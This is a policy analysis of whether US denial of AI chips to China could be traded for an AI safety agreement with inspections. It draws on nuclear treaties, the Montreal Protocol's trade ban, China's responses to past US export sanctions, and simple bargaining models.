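China still wants foreign chips and tools, which makes it look more like a reactor customer. The nuclear treaty could settle a country's status by the date of its first weapons test, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Even one old bomb changes a country's position in the world, as AI Frontiers observes, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually.

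Negotiators who copied the nuclear treaty would have to class China as either a "non-nuclear" or a "nuclear" state, and neither would work well. As a "non-nuclear" state, China would have to give up abilities its companies already have and admit inspectors whom the United States could turn away. China has the higher status in the nuclear treaty and is unlikely to accept the lower one here. As a "nuclear" state, China would escape binding limits, as would the United States, yet these two countries are the most likely to build the systems the agreement is supposed to control.

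India's 2008 exemption may be a closer match. China might buy chips for commercial data centres that are open to inspectors and keep other data centres closed, as India did with its military sites. But Washington made that offer to a country it wanted as a partner, and it regards China as its main rival. Separating civilian and military sites would also be less effective, because a company could train a model in an open data centre and copy it to a closed one.

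### Arms control between equals

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union offer another model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the United States had more and better nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. The arms race then made deterrence unstable, which led to a series of agreements that limited missile defences, abolished a class of missiles and reduced both sides' long-range forces. Each side accepted limits because the other did, and neither gave the other uranium or missiles in return.

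If this is the better model, the main thing the United States has to offer China is restraint in its own AI development, but chips could still help to close a deal. Suppose that China would lose 8 units of value from limits on its own AI and gain 6 from equal limits on American AI. It would refuse such a treaty, but would accept if it also got access to chips worth 3. Now suppose that the United States would gain 2 from the treaty without chip sales, but lose 4 in advantage by selling the chips. It would refuse a treaty that included the sales. If checks on how China used the chips cut the American loss to 1, both countries would gain, provided that the checks did not make the chips much less useful to China.

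Rewarding a rival with chips is therefore awkward, because the rival may use them to catch up. Washington did not have this problem with Taiwan. Safety technology is easier to share. Klyman and Piliero give the example of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared them with the Soviet Union because it was safer if Soviet weapons had good locks too.

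Smaller agreements need not involve chips. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required the American and Soviet navies to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest requiring similar notice of large training runs. Talks between the United States and China have so far been similarly modest. Lonergan describes the AI dialogue agreed in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, since it limits neither side and includes no verification. In Shenzhen that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

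Binding limits would need much better verification. Belfield notes that the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory, so the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other means that needed no cooperation. Satellites can photograph missile silos and data centres, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing. Inspectors who go inside to count chips might learn other secrets, as Belfield and colleagues acknowledged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The nuclear model has also weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that the old approach can work now that there are three nuclear "peers".

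### What is left of the bargain

Belfield and O'Keefe have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Belfield replies that although AI is intangible software, training the largest models takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which governments can monitor. Inspections also do not need to be perfect from the start. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on wider inspections came more than a decade after its founding. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that rapid progress in AI leaves less time to build institutions. On China, O'Keefe argues that the dangers of AI cross political systems, so an agreement may have to as well.

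Trading chips for safety rules makes most sense for countries that neither train leading models nor make advanced chips. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large importers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved toward such a trade by offering a large middle group of countries access to chips in return for security measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes this group from close allies, which faced almost no restrictions, and from countries under arms embargoes, including China.

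China could instead help enforce such a bargain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led jointly by the United States and China, whose members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that members could sell outsiders some chips if the hardware could verify that buyers were not misusing them. China would join mainly to gain limits on American AI and a say in the rules. The United States would need China's cooperation because, without it, a country that could not buy from Nvidia might turn to Huawei, much as a country cut off by the United States in the 1970s might have turned to the Soviet Union.

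## Can a ban on trade with outsiders bring them in?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that used trade restrictions to attract members. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals because they destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. Members agreed to stop trading in them with countries that had not joined. By 2010 the protocol had 196 members, including China and India, which had both initially refused to sign.

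The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders ended for any country that joined, and members also offered newcomers money. The ban's success therefore may not show that refusing to sell chips to China could bring it into an AI agreement.

### How the ban worked

The treaty's trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, had four main parts for the chemicals it first covered. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which provides the treaty's secretariat.)

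- Imports: from January 1990, members could not buy the chemicals from non-parties.
- Exports: from January 1993, members could not sell the chemicals to non-parties.
- Products: members had until January 1992 to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They would stop importing these from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect.
- Technology: members would discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and would not subsidise such exports. Equipment that reduced emissions or helped to develop substitutes was exempt.

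The original text, also published by UNEP, applied the export ban only to developing countries that had joined. A later amendment extended it to all members.

A country could escape the ban without joining. Members could keep trading with a non-party if it supplied data on its compliance and their meeting found that it fully met the treaty's limits and trade rules. They applied this exemption to Colombia, according to the rulings listed in UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, before Colombia joined in December 1993. A government could therefore end the penalty by changing its policy on the chemicals.

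### Why China, India and South Korea joined

From the start, the Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 300 grams of the chemicals per person each year (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). China and India qualified but still refused to sign. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88% of its CFCs, so China and India wanted them to pay the full extra cost of replacing the chemicals.

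At the time, the members produced and used over 90% of the chemicals. But China and India had more than a third of the world's people, and their demand for refrigerators was growing quickly. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would add as much as the world's CFC production in 1986, even if all four followed the treaty's rules for developing countries.

In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs. UNEP's *Annex IV* set its budget at $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more when other countries joined. China and India, which this clause did not name, were by far the largest countries still outside. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that its director told the meeting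 there could be no meaningful treaty without incentives for such countries. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The members also promised to transfer substitute chemicals and technology to developing countries.

The Chinese and Indian delegates said at the end of the meeting that they would recommend joining. China joined in June 1991, South Korea in February 1992 and India in June 1992, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010).

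Pfluger argues that China's main concern was economic growth. Its refrigerator makers exported a lot, so they needed to keep up with new technology and retain their customers in member countries. Its foam makers sold mostly within China, so a foreign trade ban could do them little harm, and it was the fund that persuaded them to switch. China's environment agency also gained staff training and authority by running the fund's projects.

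India was more reluctant. Two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find, and it feared depending on substitutes it could not make. It eventually joined to get money and technology and to avoid the trade restrictions.

Trade probably mattered most to South Korea, which exported refrigerators, cars and electronics to member countries. It joined eight weeks after the deadline for listing the products that members would stop buying.

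### The tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett considers the trade ban the treaty's main incentive for joining. A threat to stop trading is often hard to believe, because it also hurts the country that makes it. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* why this threat was credible. If members had cut their own production but traded freely with non-parties, production could have moved abroad, a problem called leakage. The ban reduced leakage, so members had their own reasons to enforce it.

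Barrett says that the threat of trade restrictions was enough and that members never had to impose them. This is slightly too strong, because the ban on importing the chemicals began in 1990. But the export ban had not yet taken effect when China, South Korea and India joined.

The threat also grew as more countries joined, because each new member left non-parties with a smaller market. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, an article on Barrett's views, describes a tipping point after which countries had little choice but to join.

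Suppose there are ten equal states. Joining a treaty costs a state 3, and trade with each other state is worth 1. Members trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If k of the other nine states are members, a state gets k − 3 by joining and 9 − k by staying out. It therefore joins only if

k − (9 − k) > 3, which means k > 6.

| Members among the other nine | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
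|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 |

A treaty that bans trade with outsiders has two stable outcomes. Either no state joins, because none wants to be the first, or every state joins and none wants to leave, because it would lose all its trade. Moving from the first outcome to the second is hard, since a treaty with only four members would lose them again. By 1990 the Montreal Protocol already had 60 members, including the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe, so a country that stayed out stood to lose its largest markets.

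The example so far leaves out the benefit of cutting emissions, which is the purpose of the treaty. Without that benefit, each state gets 9 if nobody joins and only 6 if everyone does, so the ban would hold them all in an agreement that leaves them worse off. Now suppose that each member's cuts are worth 1 to every other state. Each state then gets 15 if everyone joins, compared with 9 if nobody does. A state benefits from the others' cuts whether it joins or not, so the tipping point stays where it was. Without the trade ban, every state would prefer to stay out and let the others cut their emissions.

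A tariff is a milder penalty than a ban. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) modelled a group of countries that adopted a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that did not. The model divided the world into 15 regions and covered carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no large group of countries would stick to a substantial carbon price. A tariff of a few per cent could hold a large club together at $25 a tonne, but far fewer regions took part at $100, because cutting emissions then cost most of them more than paying the tariff. Similarly, in the ten-state example, if joining cost more than 9, no state would join even if all the others had.

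### Other explanations for Montreal's success

Barrett also acknowledges that conditions for the treaty were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly by causing deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so they had less reason to fight a treaty that replaced one market with another.

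These conditions help explain why rich countries acted, but neither they nor the trade ban alone were enough to bring in China and India. Both countries rejected the 1987 text, which included the ban, and agreed to recommend the treaty only at the meeting that created the fund. This suggests that money was decisive, although the ban's start date was also approaching and the membership was growing. The Chinese foam industry is better evidence, because it had little to fear from the ban and switched when the fund paid.

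Money and trade restrictions can also reinforce each other. If the members in the ten-state example pay each newcomer 2, the cost of joining falls from 3 to 1. A state will then join once six others are members, instead of seven. The Multilateral Fund worked similarly on a modest budget. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett.

Pfluger concludes that other treaties are unlikely to repeat this success unless they combine clear, affordable payments with a threat of sanctions. Barrett is also cautious about copying the ban. Severe penalties tend to be less credible, and a country that considers the agreement unfair may retaliate and start a trade war. Members might also weaken the treaty's limits so that they never face the penalties themselves.

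### How chip denial differs

The most obvious difference is that a country could end the Montreal ban on trade with it by joining, or by complying without joining. American chip controls apply to China by name, and they list no limits on AI that China could accept to have them lifted. Individual buyers can apply for case-by-case reviews of H200 sales, but these reviews offer the Chinese government no terms to accept. This is like removing the option to join from the ten-state example, so that exclusion still hurts the outsider but cannot lead it to join.

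The members of the Montreal Protocol also accepted limits themselves. Developing countries got more time and help with the cost, but all members eventually had to meet the same limits. The United States restricts China's compute without capping its own, so a Chinese official can reasonably see the controls as an attempt to win a race. It would have been hard to accuse countries of that while they were closing their own CFC plants.

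The goods are different too. Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading in something harmful that they were giving up, and newcomers got help to obtain a safer substitute. A country that joined a chip agreement would gain access to the same chips that make dangerous AI possible. Members would therefore need to check how it used them, which is much harder than counting products such as refrigerators. Industry support would also be weaker, because Nvidia has no harmless replacement to sell to China, whereas CFC makers could sell substitutes to their old customers.

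Chip denial does share one strength with the Montreal ban. The threat is credible, because Washington believes that withholding chips protects its own security. But that belief also makes a promise to resume sales harder to trust. Montreal's members had no reason to keep excluding a country once it had stopped using CFCs, whereas the United States might still want to hold back a rival that complied with every safety rule.

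### A chip ban with a way in

A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, comes much closer to the Montreal design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American threshold in January 2025 for the most capable models. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

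Members would have to declare and allow monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Small groups of chips could therefore go undeclared and unmonitored without making large training runs practical.

The rules on trade depend on membership.

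- Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, and a technical body would track each sale.
- Members would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council to buy machines for making AI chips, even from other members.
- Non-parties would face a presumption of denial for both.

The draft explains that the rule on machines is stricter because chips last only a few years, while a country could join, build factories and then leave. The notes to a version on the website If Anyone Builds It describe the freedom to make and own chips as an incentive to join. They add that non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although members could ban this too.

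The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and both would accept the same training limits. This answers the complaint that American controls bind only one side. But the trade ban would not bring China in, because China would have to agree first. The ban would then help the two governments attract or contain everyone else. The draft predicts that nearly all other countries would follow because of the two powers' influence, which is a tipping-point argument that starts with two very large members.

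China would gain less from joining than the rule on chips suggests. The council must approve sales of chipmaking machines unanimously, so the United States could still block sales to China. China would get chips and a say in the rules, but no assurance that it could use foreign machines to build a more advanced chip industry.

The draft is also far more coercive than the Montreal Protocol. A country outside the ozone treaty could keep making CFCs if it accepted the loss of trade. Under the draft, members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against any country trying to build superintelligence, so countries would join partly to avoid being attacked. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

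The draft has no general exemption for non-parties that comply, but it suggests a special arrangement for Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate membership. It could instead declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### When the outsider makes its own chips

A trade ban is weaker against a country that can replace what it loses. If nine of the ten states have joined, and the last one can replace a share s of its lost trade with its own products, it gets 6 by joining and 9s by staying out. It therefore joins only if s is less than two-thirds. If it can replace 80%, for example, it gets 7.2 outside and doesn't join. The treaty then stays at nine members, and none of its limits apply to the tenth state's AI.

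The outsider might also sell to others. A member with eight fellow members gets 8 − 3 = 5 by staying in. If it would gain more than 5 from trading with the outsider, it will leave, and others may follow. This could happen if Huawei can offer enough chips to countries that Nvidia is not allowed to supply. Two blocs could then form, and neither would gain from merging unless the terms changed.

However, making the restricted product at home does not always protect a country from a ban. China had twelve CFC factories in 1989 and did not need foreign CFCs, but a ban could still threaten its refrigerator exports and its access to the technology that would replace CFCs. Similarly, members of an AI agreement might refuse to buy AI services from a country outside it, even if that country made all its own chips.

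Such a ban would be hard to enforce. Members of the Montreal Protocol could check whether a refrigerator contained CFCs, but they dropped a plan to restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them, because experts found it impracticable. AI services mostly pose the same problem, because customs officers cannot see which chips were used to train a model or design a car.

The timing of a ban also matters. The Montreal Protocol gave governments several years' notice before most of its restrictions began, so they could join before spending much on adapting to exclusion. The United States cut off China's supply of advanced chips first and has not yet proposed terms for an agreement. In the ten-state example, if Chinese companies could now replace half of what they had lost, and three-quarters in five years, an offer that would succeed today would fail by then.

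## How did China respond to earlier technology denial?

The United States has withheld technology from China several times since 1991, often offering to restore access if China met certain conditions. China usually agreed when the conditions required only a promise, though it did not always keep its promises. It took much longer to admit inspectors. When the United States barred NASA from working with China without offering conditions for lifting the ban, China carried on with its own space station.

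### Satellites and missile sales

In 1990 China began launching foreign satellites on its Long March rockets. Many of the satellites were American-made, so launching them required American export licences. Chinese companies were also selling missile technology abroad, and Washington used the licences to pressure China over these sales.

The United States wanted China to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries that has coordinated its missile exports since 1987. The guidelines are voluntary and are strictest about missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

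In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions because China had sold Pakistan technology for the M-11, a short-range missile. According to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Constraints on Trade With China* (1991), the sanctions blocked exports of satellites, missile technology and high-performance computers to China. China tentatively promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Bush lifted the sanctions in March 1992.

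This promise may have lasted less than a year. China may have sent Pakistan M-11 missiles or related technology in November 1992, possibly in retaliation for Bush's decision to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, according to *China* (Kan 2003), a chronology written for Congress. If it was retaliating, China saw its restraint as part of a wider bargain that the United States had already broken.

President Clinton imposed new sanctions in August 1993, and American satellite makers lobbied against them. In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites, which removed much of the pressure before China had conceded anything. That October China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the MTCR limits. The wording was meant to cover the M-11, and it kept sellers from avoiding the limits by advertising a shorter range. The remaining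 sanctions ended the next month.

In November 2000, after eight years of deliberation, the Clinton administration concluded that China had sent Pakistan complete M-11 missiles. It waived the penalties in return for another pledge. China said it would not help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish rules on missile exports. The United States agreed to resume processing satellite licences.

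Less than a year later, the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for selling missile technology to Pakistan. An American law extended the penalty to Chinese government activities in fields such as space and electronics, so the sanctions cut off satellites for the whole country. China published its export rules in August 2002, shortly before a summit with President George W. Bush, but new sanctions in 2003 prolonged the satellite ban.

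The bargaining had some effect. Over a decade, China went from a tentative promise to national regulations with a list of controlled goods. Kan (2012) reports in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* that Chinese sales also shifted from hardware towards technical help, which was harder to classify. The bargaining was only a partial success, because this help allowed Pakistan to build more of its own missiles.

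China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004, but admission required every member's agreement, and not all agreed. In Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, a US official said there were doubts about whether China met the group's standards on export controls and behaviour. Arms Control Today's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK* reports that by October 2006 Washington had imposed 50 sanctions on 25 Chinese companies and other bodies over deals with Iran since 2001, and still opposed China's membership. China's application was still under review in 2026, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

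A written promise had been enough to end sanctions, but membership required other governments to trust China's enforcement. China says in China Daily's *China's Export Controls* that it has kept talking to the group and has held five rounds of dialogue.

### Joining the nuclear agreements

For years China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their nuclear monopoly. It joined on 9 March 1992, two weeks before Bush lifted the missile sanctions. The timing suggests that China wanted better relations with the West, but does not show that American pressure was the reason. France joined in the same year. The treaty let China, as a recognised nuclear power, keep its weapons and avoid the usual inspections, so joining is weak evidence about whether it would accept limits on its own AI.

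Changing China's nuclear exports was harder. In 1994 and 1995 a state-owned company sold a Pakistani laboratory 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The sale was reportedly worth only $70,000, but it put much larger American deals at risk. The United States suspended export financing for China for a month and considered sanctions that could have hurt Boeing and Westinghouse. In May 1996 China promised to supply nuclear goods only to facilities under safeguards, and the United States imposed no sanctions.

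The two countries made a clearer trade in 1997. The United States had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985 but had not put it into effect, so American companies could not sell China power reactors. China pledged to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and Clinton promised to implement the agreement. American intelligence agencies at first reported that China appeared to be keeping the pledge, but dropped this judgement in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

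In May 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group with American support. Lucas, in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed this because all five recognised nuclear powers could now coordinate their export rules. Shortly before joining, China had signed a contract to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma. Pakistan did not meet the group's condition of safeguards at all nuclear facilities, but the group's rules exempted existing contracts.

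Even after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan, and said a 2003 agreement covered them. American officials said the sale would be inconsistent with China's obligations, but the United States had weakened its own case by obtaining an exemption for India. China put the Chashma reactors under IAEA safeguards, which gave inspectors some access.

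### Inspecting American computers in China

The closest precedent for inspecting AI chips in China comes from the 1990s trade in high-performance computers. From 1996, American companies needed no licence to sell civilian buyers in China computers that performed between 2 billion and 7 billion operations a second. Although these computers were slower than any modern phone, American officials believed they could help China design and maintain nuclear weapons.

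More powerful computers needed a licence, and officials could attach any of 36 safeguards to it. These included daily checks of the computer's usage logs and quarterly audits by an independent consultant. Some buyers also had to accept short-notice inspections or remote monitoring. To get a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, the Hong Kong Observatory had to keep it behind a glass wall, watch it with cameras around the clock and admit only a few officers with security clearance, Tech Monitor reported.

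Access was formally conditional, but American officials told Congress's auditors that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring anywhere. The officials relied on the companies that had sold the computers to check that buyers complied.

China had refused American inspections since the early 1980s, citing its sovereignty, and faced few consequences. According to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of a 1999 inquiry into American technology in China, sales of computers that needed no licence rose from 23 in 1996 to 123 in 1997, and exporters planned to ship 434 in the first nine months of 1998. The committee also found that China had no real high-performance computer industry of its own. The United States therefore had considerable leverage but barely used it.

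In March 1997 a Hong Kong reseller delivered a Sun Microsystems computer to what it said was a college in Changsha. China's trade ministry first denied that the college had military links. It later told the American embassy that the college did not exist and that the real buyer belonged to a government commission for the defence industry. The computer went back to the United States that November, although the ministry had refused to help recover it.

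In the same month, Congress required officials to check every American computer faster than 2 billion operations a second sent to China or about 50 other countries of concern. In June 1998, China agreed to visits, but the agreement was not legally binding. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report from Congress's auditors, gives the results for the first year after the law passed.

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
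|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |

China was only partly to blame for the 190 computers that went unchecked. Exporters had shipped 105 of them before the June agreement, and China would not allow visits to those. They shipped another 82 later without the Chinese certificate naming the user, which the agreement required. The US government did not tell exporters to obtain these certificates until January 1999. Requests to visit the last three computers were still pending.

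If buyers had passed ten of the 191 computers to the military, inspectors who visited one computer at random would have had about a 5% chance of finding a diverted one. If they had visited half of the computers at random, they would almost certainly have found at least one. But the inspectors may not have been free to choose which computers to visit. According to the House Select Committee, China could refuse any request, insisted that its own officials carry out the checks and allowed none once a computer had been in the country for six months. The committee strongly opposed the agreement, and outsiders could not check its account because the text was secret. A US Commerce Department official confirmed that a Chinese ministry did the checks, but said that an American attaché was present.

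Finding a computer also revealed little about its use. Experts from American weapons laboratories said that users could easily conceal what they were running. Inspectors could examine the data inside a machine, but doing so was expensive and intrusive, and the inspectors had no special training in computers.

By 2002 American officials had a backlog of 700 checks in China and had checked no chipmaking equipment, according to USINFO (2002), a US government news service. In April 2004 the two countries agreed on new procedures for visits. USINFO (2004) reported that six months later a senior Commerce Department official said inspectors were meeting no resistance and had found no diversions. The official was defending the department's own agreement, but the reported cooperation was still a large change from the earlier refusals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) said both governments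 considered full implementation essential to expanding trade in civilian high technology.

Disputes over end-use checks continued. A later American programme let approved Chinese companies buy some controlled goods without individual licences if they accepted that they might be visited. eWeek reported that auditors found the United States had no agreement with China on these visits, while the Commerce Department said it could rely on the 2004 agreement. In August 2023 American officials were still telling China how they expected end-use checks to work, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

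China eventually let foreign officials visit computers on its territory, after long describing such visits as a violation of its sovereignty. It agreed to this only for American products, whereas an AI agreement would also have to cover Chinese chips.

### Exclusion from space cooperation

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China, a rule called the Wolf Amendment after Representative Frank Wolf. The ban even interrupted joint research on the Earth's shape and rotation, which NASA resumed in 2013 (Kulacki 2013, *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation*). NASA can generally still take part in multilateral projects that include China, according to Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*. Later versions of the law allow exceptions for particular activities but set no conditions that China could meet to end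 the ban.

In 2007, China expressed interest in joining the International Space Station, but it instead completed its own station, Tiangong, in 2022. An opinion article from CSIS argues that the Wolf Amendment only encouraged China to speed up its space programme. This is plausible, but in 1992 China had already made a space station the final stage of its crewed programme, so it would probably have built one anyway.

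The Wolf Amendment has not kept China dependent on other countries in space. In November 2025, Chinese inspectors found signs that debris had struck a spacecraft docked at Tiangong. The crew came home in another Chinese spacecraft, and China launched a replacement later that month, according to The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years*. American officials were still debating whether to repeal the amendment, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. By then, China had much less to gain from joining an American project.

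### Why the terms mattered

China made its clearest concessions when the United States asked for something specific and offered something in return. For example, China made missile pledges in return for satellite licences, and agreed to end new nuclear work with Iran in return for reactors. The United States made no request of China in the Wolf Amendment, and China made no concessions in response. MTCR membership was an intermediate case, because China could apply but could not be sure what would satisfy every member.

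But China could easily meet the terms on missiles because they were mostly promises. American companies pressed Washington to lift sanctions quickly, and it did so before it knew whether China would keep its word. China might have refused stricter terms that required more evidence of compliance. Before 1998, China could buy most of the computers it wanted without accepting inspections.

The United States may also have offered terms mainly where it expected China to agree. The ring magnets were worth far less than the American trade at risk, and China could give up missile sales to Pakistan without weakening its own forces. Limits on advanced AI would affect China's own economy and military, and none of the earlier bargains required it to give up a capability as important.

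China is also in a much stronger position than it was in the 1990s, when it depended on American companies for high-performance computers and still took years to agree to regular visits. It now has Huawei's chips and its own leading AI developers. Its leaders also know that the whole country once lost access to American satellites because of a single company's sales, so they may want limits on how easily Washington could withdraw chips.

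## Does denial make a rival more willing to accept inspection?

A shortage of compute could make China more willing to accept inspection. China might agree to inspection in exchange for chips, or it might fall so far behind that it wants limits on American AI and accepts inspection in return. The best-known American arguments for denial rely on the second possibility and rule out offering chips.

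### A model of the decision

Suppose the United States offers China chips in exchange for joining an agreement that limits AI training and lets inspectors in. China's decision depends on five things.

- A is how much more China would gain from foreign chips than from its outside option, which includes the chips it can make, smuggle or rent without joining.
- p is the chance that the United States gives the promised access and then keeps giving it.
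- R is what limits on American AI are worth to China.
- I is the cost of the secrets that inspection would expose.
- L is the cost of freezing China's position, including any chance of catching up that it gives up.

China joins if

pA + R − I − L > 0.

Let R be 3, I be 4 and L be 5. Without chips, joining would leave China 6 worse off, so pA has to be more than 6.

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
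|---|---|---|
| China mostly trusts the offer (A = 10, p = 0.8) | 8 + 3 − 4 − 5 | 2, joins |
| China doubts the offer (A = 10, p = 0.3) | 3 + 3 − 4 − 5 | −3, refuses |
| Domestic chips halve the gain (A = 5, p = 0.8) | 4 + 3 − 4 − 5 | −2, refuses |
| The United States sells without conditions (A = 0) | 0 + 3 − 4 − 5 | −6, refuses |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. In the last row, A is zero because China would have the chips whether or not it joined. Denial without terms also gives −6, since p is then zero and joining would not bring China any chips. The leverage comes from making access depend on whether China joins, and neither free sales nor a flat ban does that.

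A country can also keep its leverage while selling chips if it can credibly threaten to stop. Suppose China already buys American chips, and let r be the chance that sales continue even if it refuses to join. The first term becomes (p − r)A. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.1, joining is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so China joins. If China thinks there is an even chance that Washington is bluffing, r is 0.5 and joining is worth 3 − 6 = −3. With these numbers, China joins only if that raises its chance of access by more than 60 percentage points.

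The United States used reactor fuel against Taiwan in roughly this way, but chips keep working after deliveries stop. Rented compute is easier to withdraw. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a supplier can cut it off instantly, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

### Why China might doubt the offer

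The political scientist Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war (*Rationalist explanations for war*, 1995). One answer is that each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem. No higher authority can make governments keep their promises, so a state may reject a deal that suits both sides now because it expects the other to break it later.

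Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem: a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger, a state attacks to gain the advantage of striking first, or a state refuses a concession that would make its rival more powerful. Powell (2006) argues that all three arise because, when power is about to shift sharply, the side that will gain cannot bind itself to the terms it accepts today.

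The third kind applies directly to chips. According to the summary of Fearon on Wikisum, a collection of political science notes, when states bargain over resources that provide military power, neither can credibly promise to use its gains only for peaceful purposes. Washington therefore has reason to worry about what China would do with the chips.

China has a similar worry about Washington. Suppose the United States promises ten years of chips in return for limits and inspection, but stops the sales after three because its AI is so far ahead that it no longer needs China's cooperation. China can leave the agreement, but it cannot take back the secrets inspectors have learned or regain the time it lost to the limits. If China foresees this, it expects only three of the ten years of chips. That makes p about 0.3, and China refuses an offer it would have accepted from a supplier it trusted.

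Ordinary politics could have the same effect. Chatham House calls recent American policy on chip exports "mercurial", because President Trump has relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress has pushed to tighten them. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration's deal-making contradicts any commitment to strict controls. Such reversals shrink p − r, because Chinese leaders may hope that sales will resume without an agreement, which raises r, and fear that a later president will stop them despite one, which lowers p.

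Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls. It describes a middle path as more likely than either. That path could give Washington very little leverage over inspection if chip sales rise and fall for reasons unrelated to what China does about AI safety.

China can improve its terms by hiding how much it wants the chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage of compute, while officials and state media suggest that the controls are futile. Anthropic suspects that the officials are trying to influence American policy. American officials have a similar reason to exaggerate how well the controls work, so public statements from either government are a poor guide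 to A.

### Why rivals concede less than allies

Daniel Drezner's book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why economic pressure tends to work worst where governments are most willing to use it. A government that expects future conflict with another country will readily impose sanctions to weaken a likely opponent. But the target expects conflict too, so it fears that any concession will leave it weaker in the next dispute and encourage further demands. An ally has less reason to fear either outcome and gives way more easily, but governments are more reluctant to threaten allies.

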